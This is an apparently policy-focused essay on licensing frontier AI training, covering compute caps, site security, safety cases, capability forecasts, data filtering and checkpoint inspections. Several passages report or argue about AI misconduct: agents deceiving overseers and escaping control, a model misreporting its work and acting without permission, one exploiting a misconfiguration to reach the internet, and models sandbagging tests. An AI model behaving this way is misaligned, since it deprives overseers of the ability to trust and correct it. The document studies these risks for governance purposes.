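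In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI concluded that, given current alignment research, monitoring and internet security, the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. A licensing authority could treat a plan to train with such access as a reason to refuse a license, unless the developer had a convincing alternative safeguard.

To check security, the authority would ask who can reach the weights, how the site detects intruders, and how fast data can leave the building. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the site limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, copying them takes more than two days, which gives staff a much better chance of noticing. Inspectors can test the limit before training begins. The authority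 would be justified in refusing a license if the site's security doesn't match the forecasts, for example if the developer predicts a model that foreign intelligence services would want but plans to train it in a building secured only against ordinary criminals.

### Agents trained to plan over long periods

A developer could fix most of these defects and apply again. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) goes further and argues that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", systems that choose each action according to how well they expect it to serve a goal over a long period. It also argues that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. An abstract of the article also mentions mandatory reporting.

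They argue that an agent pursuing a goal for a year will usually achieve more if nobody interrupts it, corrects it or switches it off, so it has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, because it may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Testers could give it a real opportunity to escape, but that would be dangerous if the agent took it.

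This is an unusually strong reason to act before training. With most models, regulators get better evidence by waiting until training is finished. But if Cohen and colleagues are right, they would still have no reliable evidence about the goals of a capable long-term planner, and the dangerous system would already exist.

To apply the idea, a licensing authority would have to measure how far the developer is training the model to look ahead. In some forms of reinforcement learning, the developer sets a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its full value, which gives the agent an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is about 100 steps, and with γ = 0.99999 it is about 100,000. If each step takes ten seconds, those horizons last about 17 minutes and nearly 12 days. An official could find γ in a configuration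 file. Where the developer does not discount later rewards, the length of the training tasks is the best available measure.

The measure can fail because a model trained on short tasks may still plan well over long ones, and a customer can write software that prompts the model repeatedly in pursuit of a distant goal. *Position* (2025) proposes to regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. That would cover agents assembled from short-horizon models, but officials can observe such sequences only once an agent exists, so they would lose the advantage of acting early.

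The phrase "sufficiently capable" is also hard to apply before training, because the authority can only forecast whether an agent will be capable enough to fall under the ban. It could use a compute threshold instead, but would then face all the problems of counting compute.

Other critics might doubt that real models pursue their goals as consistently and intelligently as the argument from incentives requires. Tests also catch some bad behavior. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This only partly answers Cohen and colleagues, because their claim is about more capable agents, and we can infer little from catching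 one deceptive model about how many others would have passed.

A ban would also be expensive, because companies want agents that can work unattended for days, and this is one of the most valuable uses of the technology. Nobody can yet measure the harm the ban would prevent. A presumption against training on long-term goals looks more practical. Above the compute threshold, the authority would normally refuse to license training on goals that extend beyond a stated period, such as a week, and the developer would have to justify any exception.

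### One licence or several

*Certified Safe* deals with one applicant, the developer, although much of the evidence belongs to other companies. Smith's (2024) Lawfare article, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes two alternatives to separate licences for each stage. The government could grant one licence before development, with duties that last through training and release, or it could require a licence only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model.

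The last option avoids a delay before training, and a developer that wants to sell its model still has a reason to train it carefully. But the developer would discover that it had broken the rules only after paying for training. A deployment licence also comes too late to prevent theft during training and does not cover models that stay inside the company. Anderljung and colleagues included both problems among their reasons for a development licence.

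Licensing data centres separately from developers gives the authority a second source of facts. ControlAI would require large data centres to track their hardware and identify their customers. An official could then compare a developer's claim to have reserved 30,000 chips with the records of the data centre company, which could lose its own licence for lying. This check is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, as some do.

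ControlAI's training licence would require less detail than *Certified Safe* does. Applicants would present a plan for reducing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risks. In the British version, ControlAI ties these plans to the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. A third licence would cover developers who build applications on a licensed model. In the American version, these developers would declare their application's purpose and economic sector, and approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant abilities.

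ControlAI would also prohibit some things outright, even below the compute thresholds, including AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Officials would find this prohibition hard to apply to a training plan. Developers now use AI agents to check training data for mistakes, which improves the next model and may also make it safer. Read literally, the rule would forbid this checking as well as the runaway self-improvement ControlAI has in mind. A licensing authority would need a narrower test, such as whether people review the changes before they go into the training run.

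ControlAI's list also says that nobody should develop a system unless they can make a robust safety case for it. OpenAI now says it wants to do something similar itself.

### The developer's own safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends this to development, including training. This broader definition suits a training licence quite well, because the developer can argue that it will conduct the run safely.

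On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They say a developer should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

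The guidelines cover less than a training licence would. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. They also exclude the first general phase of training, which takes up 80 percent of the compute in the example project. They are more specific about reinforcement learning than most licensing proposals. Developers would have both people and AI agents review the data. They would also penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter later.

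The approval procedure resembles a small licensing system inside the company. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial press, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, writes a dissent and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

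However, all three people with a veto work for the company, which is the main difference from a licence. A court can punish a developer for training without a legally required licence, whereas a developer that ignores its own safety case has only broken a promise. A public authority can also apply the same standard to every developer, including those that would never have written a safety case voluntarily.

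OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October 2026, after adding safeguards, according to Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart. Under a training licence, the authority could have made the restart wait for the outside testers. The authority might still have missed the same weaknesses, but the decision would not have rested with the company that was paying for idle chips.

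By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. It also gave four outside organisations access to materials including checkpoints, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the four good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind them. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge its conclusions. A licensing authority would need to see that evidence even if the public could not.

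OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the company's duties under Californian and EU law. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so it does not provide a safety case for training, which concerns an earlier stage.

A state can combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case as part of the application. The developer then chooses how to argue, which is useful while the science is young and officials cannot write a sensible checklist. *Certified Safe* recommends a method called Goal Structuring Notation for some of the arguments about finished models. The writer puts the main claim at the top of a tree, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For the example project, one tree might look like this:

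- **Main claim:** During post-training, the model's agents will not damage computers outside the project.
  - **Claim 1:** The cluster has no connection to the internet. *Evidence:* the network plan and an inspector's scan.
  - **Claim 2:** An agent is unlikely to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. *Evidence:* two weeks of attacks by the developer's previous model, with every weakness repaired.
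  - **Claim 3:** Staff will notice and stop an attempt. *Evidence:* a drill in which the monitoring system caught 97 of 100 staged attempts.

The tree clearly shows what happens when a piece of evidence fails, but not whether the writer has thought of everything. thezvi has this worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which rely on listing the remaining risks, and doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. An official may also be too easily persuaded by a well-organised argument from a company that knows far more about the subject. The dissent in OpenAI's procedure is a sensible remedy, and an authority could commission its own dissent from an outside expert.

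### A short application

Suppose the example developer applies for a licence under a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, with a safety case attached. It wants to train a general-purpose model that is good at programming. The table shows what it files and what the review board finds.

| Part of the plan | What the developer files | What the board compares it with | What the board finds |
|---|---|---|---|
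| Compute | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 30,000 chips over 145 days | A cloud contract for the same chips over 180 days | Room for another 0.37 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the developer wants for trial runs and repeats after crashes |
| Data | 20 trillion tokens, listed by source, with a filter for papers on making viruses spread | 1,000 planted papers | The filter catches 930; with a second filter, the total rises to 996 |
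| Method | A familiar architecture; rewards for programming tasks of up to eight hours; no internet access | Configuration files, a repeated trial run and a network scan | The plan matches the files |
| Forecast | A score of 50 to 60 percent on a hard programming test at the end of training | The same forecasting method, applied to the developer's previous model | The method would have missed that model's score by three points |
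| Security | One data centre, certified against state-backed thieves | An inspection and a test of the limit on outgoing traffic | The limit works, but a former employee's account can still open the checkpoint store |

The board has found two faults, and the developer can repair both. Even with two filters, about 800 of the 200,000 virus papers would remain in the data. The board decides that it can accept this if the developer also tests the checkpoints for dangerous knowledge of biology. It grants the licence on these conditions:

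- The project may use at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including repeats.
- The developer must close the old account before training starts.
- It must run both filters on all new text, and ask before adding any source larger than 200 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the planned total.
- Reinforcement learning tasks may last no longer than eight hours, and the agents must stay offline.
- The developer must test every scheduled checkpoint for programming ability and biological knowledge. If a score exceeds its forecast range, the developer must tell the authority within two days and revise the later forecasts.

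The licence permits the run but not the release of the finished model.

Now suppose the developer files the same application with one change. It wants to reward the model for doing research on the web, so the agents will have live internet access during post-training. The chips, the FLOP total, the text for the main run and the site are the same, so an official who looked only at compute would see no difference between the two projects.

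The change removes the first claim in the safety case and weakens the other two. The developer tested its sandbox in a closed cluster, where an agent that escaped the sandbox still could not have reached outside systems. The monitoring system missed three staged attempts in 100, which mattered less when the agents were offline. With thousands of agents connected to the internet for about four weeks, even a low failure rate could harm people outside the project.

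The board asks whether the developer would accept a licence with the internet access removed. The developer declines, because learning to use the web is now the purpose of the project, and the board refuses the application. In its written decision, the board identifies the claim that failed and the evidence needed to restore it. The developer could apply again with a stored copy of the web inside the closed cluster. The board would have to examine the software that serves the stored pages, since an agent might escape through it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines use an internet cache as their example of a service that developers should test by attacking it before a model can.

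## What the plans reveal about the finished model

The review board in the example accepted a forecast that the model would score 50 to 60 percent on a hard programming test. It had no model to test, so it had to assume that the planned inputs determine the result closely enough to predict it. That assumption holds much better for a model's average error than for its particular abilities, which are mostly what a regulator wants to know about.

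### Predicting the average error

A language model's average error measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. For each token, the software takes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and averages the results. An error of 2.40 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9 percent, and an error of 1.92 to about 15 percent.

A scaling law describes how the error falls as the developer uses more compute. The usual form is a power law with a floor, which *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) applies to errors on tasks:

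Err(C) = κC⁻ᵝ + E∞

C is the compute, and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. κ sets the size of the error that compute can remove, and β sets how quickly that error shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose the example developer trains three small models with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and measures average errors of 2.40, 2.24 and 2.112. The first tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by 0.16 and the second by 0.128, or 80 percent as much. If the pattern continues, the floor is 1.6 and β is about 0.097, so the main run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP should end with an error of about 1.92. The three trial runs together use less than 1 percent of the main run's compute.

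Real forecasts of this kind can be very accurate. *Information Capacity* (2025) describes a method that needs only one smaller model from the same series. Using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the method predicted the average error of one with 72 billion to within 0.50 percent. Forecasts from small models to large ones generally put the error a little too high, so the large model turned out slightly better than predicted. A regulator would prefer forecasts that overestimate how good the large model will be.

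The authority can also use a forecast of average error to check the developer's honesty. If the example model finished at 1.85 instead of the forecast 1.92, the developer probably used more compute than it declared, or a better method, and an inspector could ask which.

### Predicting a particular ability

An official cannot tell from an average error of 1.92 whether the model can find a flaw in a bank's software. Models with the same average error do tend to have the same abilities, a pattern that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing average error). If a start-up plans a model whose predicted error matches that of a two-year-old model, the official can get some idea of its abilities by looking at what the old model can do. But a frontier project will usually aim for an error that no earlier model has reached,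 so the official will have no comparable model to examine.

The alternative is to extrapolate from the test scores of smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other tasks, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

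Small choices by the researchers also changed the trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one study found a clean trend and another found scores that went up and down. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, C4. When Lourie and colleagues measured average error on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed. A developer could therefore choose the test data that produce the most convenient forecast, so the authority should choose the data itself.

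Newer methods forecast more accurately than these results suggest. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), by Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, describes a method that groups tasks by how their difficulty changes with scale, forecasts the groups that scale predictably, and converts those forecasts into one for the whole test. The paper reports an average error of 1.55 percent on eight tests for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to make the forecasts, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, against 3.56 for a standard curve. But that network uses the scores a model has achieved so far, so it is better suited to updating a forecast during training than to supporting an application filed beforehand.

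The averages can also hide a large error on an important task. If a method is wrong by one point on 65 tasks and by 67 points on the last, its average error is still only 2 points. Researchers developed these methods on public tests where many smaller models had meaningful scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that one popular approach, which trains a "ladder" of small models, showed strong fits on tests where the model ranks a fixed set of answers. Tests of dangerous abilities may be different. If every small model scores zero at breaking into a well-defended network, the trend line predicts that the larger model will score zero too.

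The authority also cannot rely on an AI model for the forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave models the early scores from a run and asked them to predict the later ones. Across eight collections of runs, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 was more accurate than assuming the score would not change. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full background to the run increased its errors by 27 percent. The models also predicted gains when scores stayed flat.

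"No change" is a useful minimum standard for developers too. In the example, the board applied the developer's forecasting method to one previous model and found that the forecast was off by three points. One success is weak evidence, so the board should ask for the same check on every earlier model for which the developer kept records, and on the kinds of task it is worried about.

### The argument over sudden abilities

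Researchers have argued about this problem since at least 2022. According to Lourie and colleagues, Wei and colleagues reported that year that models below a certain size performed at or near chance on some tasks that larger models could do, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that scoring the task differently could sometimes make the jump in performance disappear.

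Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Steady progress on single steps would therefore appear in whole-task scores as almost no progress followed by a jump.

Scoring each step separately makes the forecast easier, so the authority should ask for those scores. But an attacker who needs all ten steps gets little from a model that fails at one of them, so the harm can still arrive suddenly. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Lourie and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found improvements which remained "stubbornly emergent".

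More recently, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked inside models for early signs that they would learn to copy a random sequence from earlier in the text. It examined saved checkpoints from five sets of small Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters. A component that attends to the previous token strengthened one published checkpoint before the models suddenly learned to copy. In all five sets, the jump came after about 2.1 billion tokens. The sets shared the same batch size and text length, which is consistent with the idea that these two planned settings determine the timing.

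This is encouraging, but copying is among the simplest abilities, and the researchers already knew which component to watch. Nobody knows which components to watch for the ability to design a pathogen. The smallest model also partly lost its copying component later in training, so abilities can strengthen or weaken after an inspector has measured them.

### Changes after the main run

The forecasts above mostly concern the main run, but developers now get much of a model's ability outside it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. An official using training compute to predict which model would be more capable would probably have wrongly picked GPT-4.5.

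Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, attributes this to a change in post-training, which typically took about 1 percent of the compute at the time. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train models to reason, which let developers cut the main run roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a project with $200 million of main training and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million of main training and the same post-training budget. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the test. It also covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 because it ran more experiments.

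Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its main run to continue the pattern. More compute still improved models. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above it. But developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model, and a rule based on the size of the main run does not account for them.

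Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total for much more than a year. If post-training does become a large share, total compute will again be a better indicator of ability, provided the law includes post-training in the total.

Even a complete total omits how people use the model. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts, and a program can check whether each attempt worked. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The training plan is the same whether the user runs one attempt or 100. Performance also depends on the material a user supplies, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) forecasts it from training compute and the supplied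 context together. An authority that asks for a forecast should therefore specify the tools, context and number of attempts to assume.

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators would lose two advantages of rules based on the main run if progress came instead from reasoning, use-time compute and synthetic data. Such rules had let them predict roughly how capable a new model would be and concentrate on a few large companies. Many people thought at the time that larger main runs had stopped producing much improvement, but his argument does not depend on that, because a rule based on one input becomes less reliable as soon as other inputs matter too.

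One of Caputo's suggestions is to count all compute, including the compute used to run a model. Cloud companies would report a customer who used more compute running a model than it took to train, by some margin, unless the customer was trusted or authorised. For the example project, a customer would have to generate about 75 trillion tokens to even equal the training compute. Few customers would come near that, and Caputo concedes that dangerous uses may not need extraordinary amounts of compute. The report would also arrive long after the decision on a training licence.

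His other suggestion suits a training licence better. Developers would have to report plans to use more than a certain amount of data, or any particularly sensitive data. A vetted body could also hold the most sensitive collections and control who may train on them. This would cover a small biology model that falls below a compute threshold. He doubts that data will be the main constraint on AI progress, but it could still be the constraint on a few dangerous abilities.

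### Removing dangerous material

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether a model remains ignorant of a dangerous subject if its developer removes the papers about it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and, for the others, removed documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main collection. They then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful to a weapons maker.

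The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test whose answers are harder to guess, and they showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best alternative safeguards, which developers add after training.

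This supports a data condition in a licence, but O'Brien and colleagues make fairly modest claims about it. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and somebody who can run 100 training steps can usually run more. They think good data may be harder to get than compute, since the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models also answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A separate safeguard helped against this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The models were small and weak by current standards, and multiple-choice questions measure facts more than practical skill.

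A later study, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), suggests that other data can partly make up for what the developer removes. Marosi and Antal withheld individual skills from models of chess, molecules, ordinary text and other subjects. In one experiment they trained chess models only on games in which neither player was ever in check. When these models first met a check, their top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models. The filtered models had learned a lot about good moves from other positions.

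In a related experiment, the researchers left moves that answered a check in the text but did not train the model to predict them. That model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model.

The study also gives a formula for a partial filter. If a fraction f of the relevant examples remains, then at the same average error,

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

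Here odds(1) are the odds of a legal reply from a model trained with all the examples, and odds(0) are the odds from a model trained with none. In the weaker chess models, odds(0) were about 13 percent of odds(1), so a filter that left 1 percent of the examples would leave the model with about 14 percent of the full odds. In the stronger models, odds(0) were about 1.5 percent of odds(1), and the same filter would leave 2.5 percent. The filter thus had a larger effect on the stronger models. The formula worked without adjustment for replies to check and for the capitals of countries, but it was far off for several other skills.

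Better models also needed less training to recover the skill, which is bad news for a regulator. When the researchers restored the missing examples, the most advanced chess models needed less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model would need, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent including the short warm-up before the retraining. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for a scrambled rule of equal difficulty as for the real one, so they were not just fast learners in general. A model with 7 billion parameters regained the ability to program in Rust in much the same way.

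These results don't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Marosi and Antal cite Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text and could restore the missing ability with less than 0.2 percent of the original number of training tokens. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06 percent, so it may have stopped too soon. The subjects and models differ, though, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model the size of the example project's.

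In the example, the board's test showed that two filters would remove 99.6 percent of the virus papers. An inspector can learn from this what remains in the data, but not what the model will be unable to do. Filtering is better understood as a way to make the ability slower and more expensive to acquire. It is more useful if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can control fine-tuning, than if it publishes them. The filter must also cover post-training, when a small amount of text could undo much of its effect.

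The inspector should also ask what happens to the removed papers. A developer that filters well ends up with a collection of the most dangerous text it could find, which is what an attacker would need for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release their collection.

### Data that look harmless

Removing facts is easier than controlling how a model behaves. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained unexplained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested that someone who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a set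 of selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its makers intended, compared with none of the original model's.

Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. An inspector who sampled only the answers could not have told the harmful insecure-code data set from the harmless one, so inspectors reviewing a data plan need to see the requests too.

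The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. A developer applying for a training licence could therefore test exactly the planned data on a small model, see nothing wrong, and then get a misaligned large model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. Measuring this activity may help before a later stage of post-training, but it isn't possible before the main run because no trained model exists yet.

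The amounts of data are also tiny. If each of the 6,000 tasks took 500 tokens, the set would total 3 million. The board in the example told the developer to ask before adding any source larger than 200 billion tokens, more than 60,000 times as much. The same 3 million tokens would probably have far less effect if the developer mixed them into the 20 trillion tokens of the main run, since GPT-4o was trained on them alone and at the end. A size limit is therefore reasonable for the main run but a poor rule for post-training, where the developer should report every new kind of task and the behavior it rewards.

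Sometimes even a careful reader would find nothing suspicious in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. This gives an inspector another reason to ask which model wrote any synthetic data, and a reason to ask how that model behaved.

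The effect now looks less robust than it did at first. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size the developer can choose. After training on number sequences from a model with a preference for wolves, a second model with a medium-sized add-on mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent. The figure was only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction before questioning it. The effect weakened with much larger add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights.

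That is mostly reassuring about the main run, in which a developer trains all the weights. It is less reassuring about fine-tuning as a service, because the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues could not see how OpenAI fine-tunes them. Asking where synthetic data came from takes little effort, so the authority should do it anyway, but refusing a licence over subliminal learning alone would be hard to justify.

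Filtering out unpleasant text may not prevent bad behavior either. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful material were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. If they are right, a licence can reasonably require a developer to remove instructions for making a virus from the training data, but regulators should not treat a filtered data set as evidence that the model will behave well.

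### Conditions that survive a bad forecast

The official will often have a good forecast of the model's average error, a mediocre forecast of its scores on familiar tests, and very little information about its behavior or any new dangerous abilities. The table sorts possible licensing decisions and conditions by how much they depend on the weaker forecasts.

| Decision or condition | What it takes for granted | If the forecast is wrong |
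|---|---|---|
| Refuse a model because it would be too capable | An accurate forecast of a particular ability | The authority blocks a harmless project or permits a dangerous one |
| Match site security to the predicted abilities | The same | Thieves face too little protection, or the developer pays for too much |
| Remove dangerous papers | A model without the papers will lack the ability, at least for a while | The model may learn part of the skill elsewhere, but the filter still makes misuse harder |
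| Test checkpoints and report surprises | The tests detect the ability | The authority learns of the mistake during the run |
| Cap total FLOP | The authority can count compute | The cap still holds, though the model may be more capable than expected |
| Keep agents offline | The isolation works | Agents still cannot reach outside systems, unless they are capable enough to break the isolation |
| Protect the site to one fixed standard and record incidents | Inspectors can verify both | Little changes, provided that the standard was high enough |

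Site security is the clearest case for acting before training, because nobody can recall stolen weights and an inspector can test locks, accounts and network limits without forecasting the model's capabilities. Since such forecasts are unreliable, the authority should set a high minimum level of security for every project above the compute threshold and use the forecast only to raise it. Some developers would then pay to guard models that turn out to be unremarkable, but that is probably better than guarding a dangerous model too lightly.

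Forecasts are still worth requiring, partly because wrong forecasts are informative. *Certified Safe* recommends comparing estimates with results at checkpoints to find out how unpredictable and how manageable a training run is. If a model's results repeatedly fall outside the forecast range, its developer does not understand the project very well, and the authority could respond by shortening the time between tests.

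The conditions in the example would still work fairly well if the forecast were wrong. Only the duty to report a surprising score refers to the forecast, and it takes effect when the forecast fails. The board refused the second application because of what the agents could reach, so it did not have to predict how good they would be at programming.

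## Oversight while a model is being trained

Once training starts, someone has to check whether the developer is keeping to the terms of its licence. An inspector can also test the partly trained model, which did not exist when the board issued the licence.

### Inspecting a checkpoint

An authority could inspect the run at every tenth of the planned compute, which in the example means about every two weeks, and add a few visits on dates the developer does not know. Each inspection would go in this order:

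1. The inspector confirms that the run matches its declared size and data. The developer's logs show how many chips worked on the run and for how long, and the text used so far should match the list in the application.
2. Evaluators test a copy of the latest checkpoint. Halfway through its main run a model can only continue text, so they first fine-tune the copy briefly to answer questions. Otherwise it might fail a test whose subject it knows well.
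3. They compare the scores with the forecasts. A score far below the forecast needs an explanation as much as one far above it, because a model can sometimes recognise a test and answer worse than it is able to.
4. The inspector checks security again, above all who can reach the saved copies. A developer that saves one copy a day will have 145 of them by the end of the example project, and any of the later ones would be worth stealing.
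5. The authority decides whether the run may continue, may continue with more safeguards, or must stop.

Training can continue during the inspection because the evaluators work on a copy. But if the tests take two weeks, the developer will have used another tenth of its compute by the time the results arrive, so the authority needs tests that take days.

### A score above the forecast

Suppose one of the example's biology tests asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. The developer forecast a score of 35 to 45 percent at half the planned compute and 45 to 55 percent at the end of training. The board approved safeguards that would still be adequate at 60 percent. The project reaches the halfway point, 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on day 73, and the checkpoint answers 104 of 200 questions correctly, or 52 percent.

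The score of 104 out of 200 could be luck, since a model that would get 45 percent of such questions right in the long run has about a 3 percent chance of scoring at least that high. The evaluators write 200 new questions, and the checkpoint gets 105 right. Such a model would have about a 1 in 500 chance of doing that well on all 400. The new questions also rule out the first set having leaked into the training text as the explanation for the high scores.

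The inspector then checks whether the developer used more compute than it declared. The forecast's midpoint rises 10 points, from 40 to 50 percent, when compute doubles. At that rate, 12 extra points would take about 2.3 times the declared compute, or roughly 69,000 chips instead of 30,000. The site would have drawn 97 megawatts instead of 42, and the power company's records show that it did not. The model's average error also exactly matches the developer's prediction, so the model hasn't become better at everything.

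On day 50 the developer added 150 billion tokens of laboratory manuals to the training data. This was legal because the licence required permission only for sources above 200 billion tokens. Both filters let the manuals through because the developer had built them to catch papers on making viruses spread, not manuals on growing cells.

The board could order the developer to go back to the day-50 checkpoint and train again without the manuals. That would waste 23 days of chip time, or about $33 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would also bring the project's total to 1.74 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the board would have to raise its cap of 1.6 × 10²⁶. The board could instead let the run continue unchanged. If the score keeps rising at the forecast rate, it will reach about 59 percent at the end of the main run and 62 percent at the end of the project, which is more than the safeguards allow for.

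The board lets the main run continue with added safeguards. The developer must drop the manuals from the remaining training text, although this won't remove what the model has already learned from them. It must test the model after every twentieth of the training compute instead of every tenth, and give fewer people access to the checkpoints. It may not begin post-training until it has safeguards that would be adequate at a score of 70 percent, and if the score passes 60 percent before those safeguards are in place, it must stop training. A first result of 75 percent would have justified stopping at once, because the saved copy would already have been more dangerous than anything the site was prepared to protect.

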